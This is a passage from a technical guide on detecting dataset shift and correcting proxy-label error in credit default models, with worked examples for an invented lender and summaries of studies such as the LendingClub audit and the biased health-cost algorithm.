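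Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for labels the "blind period". He added artificial shifts to about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud dataset and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift. It could not detect concept shift when the features stayed the same, because nothing in the available data had changed.

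Some monitoring tools estimate performance during this period from the model's own predicted probabilities. Solozobov points out that this method depends on the model still being calibrated. In the recession that hurts band B, the invented lender's model would still predict a recorded default rate of 8.9% when the new rate was 11.0%.

Once the new labels arrive, the lender can add them to the features in the classifier that separates old cases from new. If p(y|x) hasn't changed, the labels shouldn't improve the classifier. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) ran this test on fraud data and found no improvement. In a second test, a fraud model's performance didn't fall significantly in any of four later periods. The paper concludes that there was no concept drift, though it acknowledges that stable performance alone wouldn't rule it out.

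That conclusion seems a little strong because fraud made up only 3% to 4% of cases, so even a large change in its causes would leave the classifier few cases from which to detect it. The invented lender has the same problem. When the recession raises band B's recorded default rate from 20.5% to 27.5%, adding the label improves the best classifier's accuracy from 50% to only 51%. With 5,000 old and 5,000 new test cases, that is about two standard errors above chance. Comparing band B's default rates directly in the same cases gives a difference of about 4.5 standard errors. A lender that suspects a change in a particular group should therefore check that group's default rate first.

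### Estimating a new default rate from old mistakes

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate a new p(y) without new labels. In its example, a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients in January. Some of these predictions will be wrong, but the method can correct the estimate by using the training data to measure how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

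A *confusion matrix* records these mistakes by counting each combination of predicted and actual class. For two classes, let h be the share of defaulters whom the model flags as risky and f the share of non-defaulters whom it flags. If a share r of new applicants will default, the model will flag:

flagged share = h × r + f × (1 − r)

The lender can observe the flagged share, so it can solve for r:

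r = (flagged share − f) / (h − f)

The method makes three assumptions. p(x|y) stays the same, so h and f do too. The training data contains every class that occurs in the new data. The model flags defaulters and non-defaulters at different rates, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, since h and f account for its mistakes. With more than two classes, the calculation inverts the whole confusion matrix.

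Suppose the invented lender flags everyone in band B. According to its records, 69.0% of defaulters and 26.2% of non-defaulters are in that band. When failures double and the flagged share reaches 32.3%, the formula gives:

(0.323 − 0.262) / (0.690 − 0.262) = 14.2%

The estimate is very close to the new recorded default rate of 14.3%, but the true failure rate is 16%. The lender calculated h and f from recorded labels, so the method estimates how many borrowers will get a default label.

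The estimate is much worse if p(x|y) changes. In the earlier example, advertising brought in more of band B, and the implied failure rate was 78% instead of 10%. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without assumptions about how the data changed.

### Comparing an old model with a retrained one

A lender with enough new labels can train a new model and compare it with the old one on the same recent loans. If the new model does much better, p(y|x) has probably changed. If it does about the same, the old model has lost little on the measure the lender used.

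The choice of measure matters a great deal. In the recession example, the old and new models both put band B above band A, so they have exactly the same AUROC. The gap is zero even though band B's true failure rate has risen from 15% to 25%. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, would improve by 0.0015, because the predictions for 30% of applicants improve by seven percentage points:

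0.30 × 0.07² = 0.0015

This looks tiny next to a typical Brier score, so a lender should convert such gaps into percentage points or money before calling them small.

### Brazilian credit data before and during the pandemic

Each of these tests has its own scale, which makes it hard to say which kind of shift is largest. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, addressed this with a method called DetectShift. It tests for five changes: in p(x,y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x). It measures all of them with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, taken over the new data. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. (The population stability index is the sum of this divergence in both directions, from old to new and from new to old.)

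The divergences add up in two ways:

total shift = shift in p(x) + shift in p(y|x)

total shift = shift in p(y) + shift in p(x|y)

DetectShift trains one classifier to separate old from new cases using the features and labels, and another using only the features. It converts their predictions into estimates of the total shift and the shift in p(x), then subtracts to find the shift in p(y|x). To test whether p(y|x) has changed, it replaces the new labels with random draws from a model of p(y|x) and checks whether the estimated shift is unusually large with the real labels compared with the random ones. The test's false alarm rate is reliable only if that model is good.

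For the invented lender's recorded labels, the exact divergences are:

| What happens | Shift in p(x) | Shift in p(y\|x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band B grows to half of applicants | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |
| A recession hurts band B | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| The label catches fewer failures in band A | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| The same, while risk in band A doubles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The growth of band B has a divergence about 20 times that of the recession, but only the recession makes the model's predictions worse. Comparing shifts on a common statistical scale therefore does not show which is more harmful.

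Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to the credit bureau Experian's data on one million Brazilians, collected monthly from August 2019 to May 2020. They used 20,000 people from each month and the five most important features of a credit risk model. These features covered punctuality in paying credit card bills, the number of active contracts and the amounts involved. The label was whether a person would delay a debt payment for 30 days in the next three months.

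The total shift, the shift in p(x) and the shift in p(x|y) grew from the start. This was expected, since people use credit differently as prices, interest rates and holiday expenses change. From the February 2020 data, whose labels covered the first months of the pandemic, the gap between the total shift and the other two widened. Because of how the divergences add up, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) had therefore become a larger part of the total.

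They speculate that relief from banks and credit bureaus, including longer payment intervals and lower interest rates, was responsible. A lower rate can reduce the real risk by making a debt easier to pay, whereas a longer interval moves the due date, so someone with the same money problems may no longer be 30 days late. If the lender's target is whether people can repay, the longer interval changes the label's error process. DetectShift would report a shift in p(y|x) in both cases.

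### Concept shift among people the model has never seen

The usual definition of concept shift compares p(y|x) in old and new data for the same x. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this is a problem when some values of x occur in only one of the two datasets. If a lender has never lent to band B, it has no old default rate for that band, and any rate would be consistent with its data.

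They solve this by pairing old cases with similar new ones. *Optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to turn one set of cases into the other, where moving a case costs more the further its features have to change. The cost measures covariate shift. The average difference between the outcome distributions of the paired cases measures concept shift. They then prove a limit on the error in the new data:

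new error ≤ old error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

Here, a depends on how sharply the model's predictions and its loss function can change, and b depends on how sharply the loss changes with the label. Users can estimate this limit from samples, unlike earlier limits of this kind. In tests on enzymes and images, the limit broadly followed the actual error.

A drawback of the new definition is that the pairs may contain different kinds of people. Suppose the invented lender had trained its model only on data from band A and now lends only to band B. The method would pair salaried borrowers with borrowers who have irregular incomes and count the 16.55-point difference in their recorded default rates as concept shift, even if neither band had changed.

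Random outcomes also inflate the estimate, because it compares individual labels rather than probabilities. Chen and Xia tested this on simulated data with a true concept shift of 1.0. The estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 1.45 when the standard deviation was 2.0. Credit outcomes are very noisy in this sense. For two samples from the unchanged invented lender, the method would estimate a concept shift of about 0.15, even if it paired people only within their own band. The recession would raise this to only about 0.16. A lender should therefore compare any estimate with one from two random halves of its old data.

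### An audit with its rules fixed in advance

A lender that runs many tests can always find one to support the explanation it prefers. Shoeibi and colleagues tried to prevent this in their audit of LendingClub loans, in which they applied models trained on 2013 loans to loans from 2016. They fixed the thresholds and decision rules before the first official run. The audit has five layers:

| Layer | What it compares | Rule | Result |
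|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The 2013 models' AUROC on held-out 2013 loans and on 2016 loans | Stable if it drops by less than 0.02 | Rose by 0.007 to 0.017 |
| Gap to a retrained model | AUROC of the 2013 models and of models trained on 2016 loans, on the same 2016 loans | Small below 0.02, large from 0.05 | 0.013 on average |
| Calibration | Predicted and recorded default rates, before and after an intercept shift | Poor above 0.05; mostly fixed if the error at least halves and is no more than 0.05 | 0.071 to 0.081 before, 0.005 to 0.029 after |
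| Feature stability | How well each feature alone predicts default in the two years | Low instability up to twice the random variation, high from three times | 2.5 times for numerical features, 1.4 times for categories |
| Positive control | The gap to a retrained model after deliberate changes to the 2016 labels | Detected if the gap exceeds the real one by at least 0.05 and grows with each level | Clear only at the strongest level, and only for random forests |

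The intercept shift is the correction described earlier, which adds one constant to the log odds. It relies on the 2016 default rate, so here it serves as a diagnosis and can't be used as a correction.

Seven rules turn the results into a reading:

| Rule | Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | AUROC and features are stable, and the gap is small | No evidence of a strong change in p(y\|x) |
| B | Calibration is poor, but the intercept shift mostly fixes it | The main risk is a changed default rate, not a failure of ranking |
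| C | The gap is large or features are unstable, but AUROC is stable | p(y\|x) may have changed in places, while other features preserve the ranking |
| D | Calibration stays poor after the intercept shift, and the gap is large | The default rate and p(y\|x) may both have changed |
| E | The models miss the deliberate changes at the medium or strong level | The audit cannot support strong claims |
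| F | The models detect only the strongest deliberate changes | The audit may miss subtler shifts |
| G | Everything is stable and the positive control works | Limited evidence of harmful change |

Shoeibi and colleagues found that rule B fitted the comparison between the years. When they applied models trained on 2013 debt-consolidation loans to 2013 credit card loans, the result was close to rule A. Because the positive control was weak, their overall reading was closest to rule F.

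The audit's positive control is valuable because a finding of no shift means little unless the tests could have detected one. The control changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the 2016 labels, using a rule based on debt-to-income ratio and credit score. Even at 9.2%, neither logistic regression nor gradient boosting passed the threshold, though gradient boosting came close. For those two model types, rule E arguably fits better than rule F. The invented lender's recession would change only about 2% of the recorded labels, so an audit like this could easily miss it.

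The rules fixed in advance did not specify how to average the positive control across models. At the strongest level, the margin over the real gap was 0.055 when every run was weighted equally and 0.048 when every type of model was, so the choice of average determined whether the margin exceeded the 0.05 threshold.

They also describe the average gap in Brier score between the old and retrained models, 0.0076, as small. But if the retrained models' probabilities are about right, a gap of that size means the old predictions were typically off by nearly nine percentage points. This agrees with the calibration results, and an error that large would matter to any lender that sets prices from the probabilities.

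### Why nobody can say whether LendingClub's borrowers became riskier

The recorded default rate was 15.60% for 2013 loans and 23.28% for 2016 loans. The dataset's publishers had removed every loan without a final outcome, which could produce such a difference even if borrowers had not become riskier.

Suppose that 16 of every 100 loans issued in 2013 and in 2016 will eventually default. All the 2013 loans have finished, so their recorded default rate is 16%. The 2016 loans are younger, and only 12 of their 16 defaults have happened so far. Borrowers will repay the other 84 loans, but they have paid off only 40 early, and 44 are still running. After the publishers remove unfinished loans, 52 remain, of which 12 are defaults, a rate of 23.1%.

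These numbers are invented, and the effect could also go the other way if early repayment were more common than early default. To find out, Shoeibi and colleagues would have needed each loan's length, the date it reached its outcome, and the date the data were extracted, but the file they analyzed has none of these. They had listed unfinished loans as a possible source of bias before running the audit, and they later looked for a pattern by month of issue, but the results were inconsistent. They therefore report the mismatch without attributing it to a cause.

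A lender with its own records can avoid this problem by giving both years the same outcome window, such as default within 12 months, and including every loan at least 12 months old, whether or not it has finished. If the difference disappears, removing unfinished loans probably caused it.

### Signs that the measurement has changed

All these tests compare recorded data with other recorded data, so they never detect a constant error in the label. They can detect a change in the label, but they can't distinguish it from a change in risk. To do that, the lender needs evidence that most monitoring reports leave out.

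*A jump on the date of a rule change* is the easiest sign to check. The lender can plot defaults both by the month it recorded them and by the month it granted the loans. If it started accepting riskier people in July, defaults will rise only among loans granted from July onwards, whereas a change to its billing system in July will make recorded defaults jump at once for loans of every age. A sudden recession can also affect all loans together, so timing alone isn't proof. The evidence is stronger if the jump is confined to accounts under the new rule, or if two branches adopted the system in different months and recorded defaults at each jumped in the month it switched. Running the old and new rules side by side for a few months would show the effect directly.

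*Two labels for the same loans may also diverge.* Suppose the invented lender also records whether it wrote off any debt within 24 months, and that this second label catches 70% of band A's failures and wrongly marks nobody. When the recorded rate for 90-day arrears falls from 3.95% to 2.45%, the write-offs help to explain why:

| | 90-day arrears | Write-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.95% | 3.5% |
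| After, if payment holidays hide arrears | 2.45% | 3.5% |
| After, if borrowers have become safer | 2.45% | 1.7% |

New York Fed researchers made a similar comparison when they used government figures to find student loan arrears missing from credit records. The method fails if both labels change together, for example because a payment holiday also delays write-offs.

*Losses may stop following recorded defaults.* If the invented lender loses €2,500 on each failure, it loses an average of €125 per band A loan, or about €3,160 per recorded default. When payment holidays hide half of the failures that the label used to catch, the loss per recorded default rises to about €5,100. If the true failure rate in band A also rises from 5% to 10.2% at the same time, none of the shift tests can detect the change, because the features are unchanged and the recorded rate stays at 3.95%. The average loss,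 however, rises to about €254 per loan, or about €6,440 per recorded default.

This ratio can also change for other reasons, such as larger loans or lower recoveries from people who default. Losses take time to appear, but a lender can get an earlier sign by comparing the instalments due each month with the cash it received.

The same calculation can reveal a label error that has stayed constant over time. In band B, the loss per recorded default is about €1,830, against €3,160 in band A, because so many of band B's recorded defaulters later repay. If loans in the two bands are similar in size and lose about the same amount when they fail, the lender should check whether "default" means the same thing in each band.

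## How to measure the gap between label and target on a checked sample

If the invented lender suspects that "default" means something different in band B, it needs a *checked sample*, a subset of cases for which it knows both the recorded label and the target quantity, or at least a better measure of the target. It can then count how often the label misses a failure and how often it marks a good payer as a default.

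### Where the true outcomes come from

Lenders have an advantage over many other users of proxy labels because loans end, so they can eventually see the outcome. The invented lender can look up the 36-month loans it granted more than three years ago and see who repaid in full. If its systems hold the final balances, it can easily check every old loan. It needs a sample only where somebody has to read a file, for example to find out whether a borrower owed a disputed sum.

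Finished loans show how the label worked three or more years ago, but a new billing system or payment holidays may have changed that since. Recomputing the labels of younger loans with a longer window, such as 24 months instead of 12, is quicker but helps only with failures after the first 12 months.

The lender can also compare recorded default with the money it lost. The loss is close to what matters for pricing, but it is a different target from failure to repay. A borrower who stops paying in month 33 has failed to repay in full, yet may already have paid back more than they borrowed.

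Whichever method the lender uses, the sample has to include loans without a default label, because reviewing only recorded defaults can't reveal failures that the label missed. Before seeing a loan's label, reviewers should also decide whether the loan failed.

### Default and money lost on the same loans

Few published studies seem to compare two outcomes for the same borrowers. The clearest examples compare default with investors' returns on peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals fund other people's loans.

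Wang and Ni (2020), in *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending*, did this for 1,123,895 finished LendingClub loans. A loan counted as a default if LendingClub had charged it off, meaning it was more than 150 days past due.

| | Paid back more than the amount lent | Paid back no more than the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully paid | 904,086 | 0 |
| Charged off | 18,950 | 200,859 |

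If the target is whether investors lost money, the default label catches every loss and wrongly marks 2.1% of the other loans as losses. Of the recorded defaults, 8.6% made a profit. The label is fairly good, but the definition of profit is generous, because a loan that returned one dollar more than the principal after three years counts as profitable even though a savings account would have earned more. The table also covers all borrowers together, so it can't show whether the label is worse for some than for others.

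Lyócsa et al. (2022) trained some models to predict default and others to predict returns, using about 10,000 loans from LendingClub and another 10,000 from Bondora, an Estonian platform. Defaulted Bondora loans in the training data lost 44% a year on average, but the best of them earned 60%. The models that predicted returns made an average of 26.7% more total profit on Bondora and 21.5% more on LendingClub than the models that predicted default.

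Some of that advantage probably comes from the cut-off rather than the label. Lyócsa et al. trained the default models on data in which half the loans had defaulted, and rejected any loan with a predicted default probability above 50%. After correction for prior odds, that cut-off corresponds to a real default probability of about 22.5% on Bondora. But good Bondora loans earned 27% on average, so a loan with average returns would break even at a default probability of about 38%. The cut-off therefore excluded many loans that were worth making. One default model, a random forest, accepted about as many loans as the return models, and its profit of €0.69 million was within their range of €0.66 million to €0.72 million.

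Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto (2016), in *The use of profit scoring as an alternative to credit scoring systems*, had earlier used a study of 40,901 loans to argue for predicting returns. They noted that the riskiest loans also carry high interest, which can make up for defaults. Fitzpatrick and Mues (2021), in *How can lenders prosper?*, also conclude that investors could earn more by predicting returns directly. These studies help investors choose a target, but a lender still has to check its own loans to learn how often its label is wrong.

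### How many loans to check

Suppose the invented lender checks 1,000 loans at random. It will find about 80 true failures, of which its label caught 57, so the estimated true positive rate is 71%. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of loans:

standard error = √( TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of failures ) = √( 0.71 × 0.29 / 80 ) = 5 percentage points

The estimates for each band are less precise:

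| | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans checked | 700 | 300 |
| True failures among them | 35 | 45 |
| True positive rate, with standard error | 60% ± 8.3 | 80% ± 6.0 |
| Good payers among them | 665 | 255 |
| False positive rate, with standard error | 1% ± 0.4 | 10% ± 1.9 |

With 35 failures in band A, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 44% to 76%. To reduce the standard error to five percentage points, the lender would need 96 failures, which means checking about 1,920 band A loans.

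Using the pooled error rates for both bands saves the lender effort, but it gives worse estimates of each band's failure rate than leaving the label alone. The pooled true positive rate is 71% and the pooled false positive rate is 3.5%. If the lender uses these to work back from the recorded default rates, it gets a true failure rate of 0.7% for band A and 25.1% for band B, when the real rates are 5% and 15%. The mistake is easy to miss because the overall rate still comes out correctly at 8%.

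### Choosing which loans to check

In *stratified* checking, the lender divides its loans into groups and decides how many to check in each. It then weights each checked loan by the number of loans it represents.

Checking equal numbers of loans with and without a default label finds far more failures than random sampling, but nearly all of them are among loans already labeled as defaults. The main uncertainty in band A is the number of failures among the 67,235 loans without a default label, where only one in 48 failed.

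It helps more to divide those loans by other signs of trouble. Suppose that 3,000 of them had a missed payment between months 10 and 24, and that this group contains 1,120 of the band's 1,400 missed failures. With 700 checks in band A, the designs compare as follows:

| | Random | Half with a default label | Divided by label and missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, default label | 28 | 350 | 100 |
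| Checked, no default label but a missed payment | 30 | 16 | 150 |
| Checked, neither | 642 | 334 | 450 |
| True failures found | 35 | 273 | 134 |
| Standard error of the true positive rate | 8.3 points | 8.8 points | 4.2 points |

The last design halves the standard error, although it yields only half as many failures as the second. The figure of 4.2 is approximate because the lender would expect only about two failures among the 450 loans with neither sign, and each would represent 143 loans.

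(Some improvement is available without any new design. The lender knows the recorded default rate for all its loans, and reweighting the random sample to match it would reduce the standard error from 8.3 to 6.8 points.)

The weights are essential. In the second design, the label flagged 266 of the 273 failures found, so a reviewer who left out the weights would report a true positive rate of 97% instead of the correct 60%.

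### A health program that predicted cost instead of illness

In the best-known check of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

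The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll their other patients who scored above the 55th. The recorded label, cost, was a proxy for the target, the need for care.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's later costs and to health records, which included diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory tests. This let them compare the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

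The algorithm looked fair when measured by cost but not when measured by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

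The explanation was the use of cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, such as transport and job demands, and lower trust in doctors contributed to this. Cost and illness are highly correlated overall, so the label might have passed a check that pooled all patients.

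A simulation measured the effect on admissions by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same features with different labels. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in a held-out third of the data:

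| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the values in the other columns changed much less. The share did not reach 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the following year, which are not available when a model makes its prediction.

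The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrollment at each score had been random.

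This evidence is strong because the researchers had the scores, the label and several measures of health for the same people. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results partly address this, but only for patients who had the tests.

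Another possible problem is that the program itself changes the outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling someone in a treatment program can raise their costs while improving their health. Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this and ruled out a large effect on their health measures.

### Correcting an average with a checked subset

A lender that only wants an overall failure rate doesn't need to estimate the error rates at all. It can average the proxy label over all its loans and add the mean difference between target and label on the checked ones:

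estimate = average of Y over all loans + average of (Y* − Y) over the checked loans

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose that the invented lender has 100,000 loans with a recorded default rate of 8.9% and checks 1,000 of them at random. It finds 23 failures without a default label and 32 good payers with one:

8.9% + (23 − 32) / 1,000 = 8.9% − 0.9% = 8.0%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and derives its variance. For the lender, the formula gives a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.86 from the 1,000 checked loans alone. Adding the 99,000 unchecked loans therefore improves precision only about as much as checking 300 more loans would. The gain is small because the label is wrong for 5.5% of loans, which is a high error rate when only 8% fail.

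The lender can do better by giving the label less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with a weight λ:

estimate = λ × average of Y over the unchecked loans + average of (Y* − λY) over the checked loans

This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the label is biased, because the second term cancels, on average, any error the label adds to the first. With λ = 0, the lender ignores the label, and with λ = 1 it uses the full correction. The best value here is about 0.61, which reduces the standard error to 0.66 points, as if the lender had checked 1,700 loans.

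The two bands need separate corrections. Subtracting 0.9 points from each band's recorded rate would give 3.0% for band A and 19.6% for band B, and would move band A's rate further from its true value. The lender has to calculate each band's correction from checked loans in that band.

The method also depends on where the checked cases come from. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the bias cancels because the average label has the same expected value in the checked and unchecked groups. Choosing the checked cases at random from a single population guarantees this, but a lender that checks loans from 2022 and applies the correction to loans from 2026 doesn't have that guarantee.

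### When a language model supplies the labels

Researchers increasingly use this approach with labels from large language models, which can classify thousands of texts cheaply but make systematic mistakes. A lender might use such a model to classify whether each borrower was in lasting difficulty, based on its collection notes, and have staff check a random subset.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such mistakes affect research conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science that already had human labels, such as identifying the political position of a text, and used 18 language models to produce 13 million new labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with each set of labels and compared the conclusions with those from the human labels.

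The larger models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Most often, they missed a real effect. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result counts as wrong if it falls on the other side of the conventional significance threshold, and error rates were close to 70% for results near that threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably label more accurately, but even highly accurate models sometimes led to false conclusions.

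Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using a human-labeled subset. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, tests found an effect in about 10% of cases where none existed. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction raised this false positive rate to 30–40%. Statistical corrections brought it down to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

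The invented lender's uncorrected default rate has a standard error of only 0.09 percentage points because it comes from 100,000 labels, but it is centered on the wrong value. After correction, the standard error is about seven times as large because most of the information about the target comes from the 1,000 checked loans. Small real differences that looked significant before correction may no longer look significant.

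A lender can recover some precision by keeping the language model's full set of probabilities instead of only its most likely label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can affect how efficient the corrected estimate is. With probabilities, a note that the model rates 55% likely to describe lasting difficulty counts differently from one it rates 99% likely.

Human checkers make mistakes that no correction can remove, so it helps to measure how consistent they are. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used human annotations to correct the errors of a program that extracts answers from language models' output. For 160 examples with two annotations, Cohen's kappa was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, checkers can also agree because they make the same mistake. Two loan officers who both treat every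 restructured loan as repaid would agree almost perfectly, so a lender should have them check some cases against the final payment records.

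## How to correct a model for label error, and when to change the label

Once the hypothetical lender knows how often its label is wrong, it can use those error rates to correct its model. It can also change the label so that there is less error to correct. Either step can backfire. For example, a correction based on the wrong error rates can do more harm than the original label.

### Moving the cut-off

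Hand worked out the simplest case, in which the label is wrong for the same small share δ of failures and of good payers. Let r be a borrower's true odds of default and r* the odds according to the records. Then:

r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1), where ε = δ / (1 − δ)

This pulls the recorded odds towards 1. If δ is 5%, a true risk of 1% looks like 5.9%, a true risk of 99% looks like 94.1%, and a risk of 50% stays the same. Most borrowers repay, so in lending this kind of error makes almost everyone look riskier than they are.

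A lender that only accepts or refuses people can keep its model and move the cut-off. If it wants to refuse applicants whose true odds exceed k, it should refuse those whose recorded odds exceed k* = (k + ε) / (εk + 1). For a true cut-off of 10%, k is 0.111 and k* is 0.163, which is a recorded risk of 14%. The lender in the earlier example kept its cut-off at 10%, so it turned away people with a true risk as low as 5.6%.

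Hand mentions a second problem, which moving the cut-off doesn't solve. Label errors shrink the differences between borrowers, so the boundary is harder to estimate. He recommends simpler models here because the data contain too little information to estimate fine details accurately.

### Working back to the true rate

The general correction allows the two kinds of error to differ. It is the earlier formula for the true rate behind a recorded one. If a is the label's false positive rate and b its false negative rate, the share of real failures that it misses, the formula becomes:

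P(Y\*=1|x) = (P(Y=1|x) − a) / (1 − a − b)

With each band's own error rates, this recovers the right answers:

Band A: (3.95% − 1%) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.40) = 2.95% / 0.59 = 5%

Band B: (20.5% − 10%) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 10.5% / 0.70 = 15%

The correction still works when the risk changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. When failures doubled in the earlier example, the recorded rates rose to 7.1% and 29.5%, and the same formula recovers the true rates of 10.3% and 27.9%. But if payment holidays have cut band A's recorded rate to 2.45%, the formula with the old error rates gives 2.5%, while the true rate is still 5%.

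The formula also shows why one cut-off can't work for both bands. A true risk of 10% corresponds to a recorded risk of 6.9% in band A and 17% in band B. If the lender has more features and the error rates are constant within each band, a band A applicant with a recorded risk of 8% has a true risk of 11.9%, and a band B applicant with a recorded risk of 16% has a true risk of 8.6%. The lender should refuse the first applicant and accept the second, although the second has the higher recorded risk.

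As the earlier calculation showed, correcting with pooled error rates makes the estimates less accurate, giving failure rates of 0.7% for band A and 25.1% for band B. The pooled false positive rate of 3.5% is too high for band A, so the formula treats nearly all of the band's recorded defaults as mistakes. The rate is too low for band B, so the estimate still counts many temporary arrears as failures. If each failure loses €2,500, the lender would allow €17 per loan in band A, where the expected loss is €125, and €627 in band B, where it is €375. The uncorrected allowances of €98.75 and €512.50 were closer to the expected losses in both bands.

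*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a language model's labels to estimate how much of what people view breaks a platform's rules. If the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content, a correction based on error rates from a convenience sample will be wrong. The false positive rate matters most when violations are rare.

Even with the right formula, the corrected failure rate is imprecise when the lender has to estimate the error rates. With 700 checked loans in band A, its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the failure rate counted directly from those 700 loans. A lender that has checked a random sample of the loans it wants to know about therefore gains nothing from the formula. The formula is more useful when the checked loans come from another period, with a different failure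 rate but the same error process.

### Training with a corrected loss

The lender can also build the correction into training. A loss function scores a prediction against an outcome, and training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the loss so that its average over the label errors equals the loss on the true outcomes. Let ℓ(1) be the loss if the borrower fails and ℓ(0) the loss if the borrower repays. The corrected losses for a recorded default and a recorded good payer are:

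L(1) = [ (1 − a) × ℓ(1) − b × ℓ(0) ] / (1 − a − b)

L(0) = [ (1 − b) × ℓ(0) − a × ℓ(1) ] / (1 − a − b)

Here are the results for band B with squared error as the loss:

| Prediction for band B | Average loss, recorded labels | Corrected loss, recorded labels | Average loss, actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1660 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| 20.5% | 0.1630 | 0.1305 | 0.1305 |

Both losses use the same flawed labels, but the ordinary loss is lowest when the model predicts 20.5%, while the corrected loss is lowest when it predicts the true rate. The lender can therefore use the corrected loss to test a model as well as to train one.

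A corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is, as van Rooyen and Williamson note. For a recorded good payer, the corrected loss at a prediction of 15% is −0.08. The correction also makes training less stable. In Natarajan and colleagues' upper bound on a model's error, the term for the model's complexity grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − a − b). That factor is 1.7 for band A, but would be 3.4 if payment holidays cut the share of failures caught to 30%.

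Logistic regression remains practical because its loss stays convex after the correction, so fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Natarajan and colleagues report accuracy above 88% on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. Their theory assumes that the error rates are known and depend only on the true class. In their experiments, they tuned the rates by cross-validation, which would be risky for a lender whose validation labels are flawed in the same way.

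Another approach, called forward correction, keeps the loss unchanged and converts the prediction. If the model predicts a true risk of 15% for band B, the training procedure converts this to a recorded rate of 10% + 0.70 × 15% = 20.5% and compares that with the labels. This avoids the negative losses, which can make a large model's training collapse.

Forward correction can also fail, even with the exact error rates. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, gave image classifiers those rates. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell back to the level of a network trained without correction.

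A large network eventually memorizes individual labels. Suppose it memorizes that a band A borrower has a default label. Because the label marks 60% of failures and only 1% of good payers, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting certain failure. For a borrower without a default label, it gets the lowest loss by predicting certain repayment. The model then reproduces the labels it was supposed to correct. A logistic scorecard with 15 features can't memorize 100,000 loans, but a lender using a large neural network should stop training early and use checked loans to decide when.

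### When the errors depend on the features

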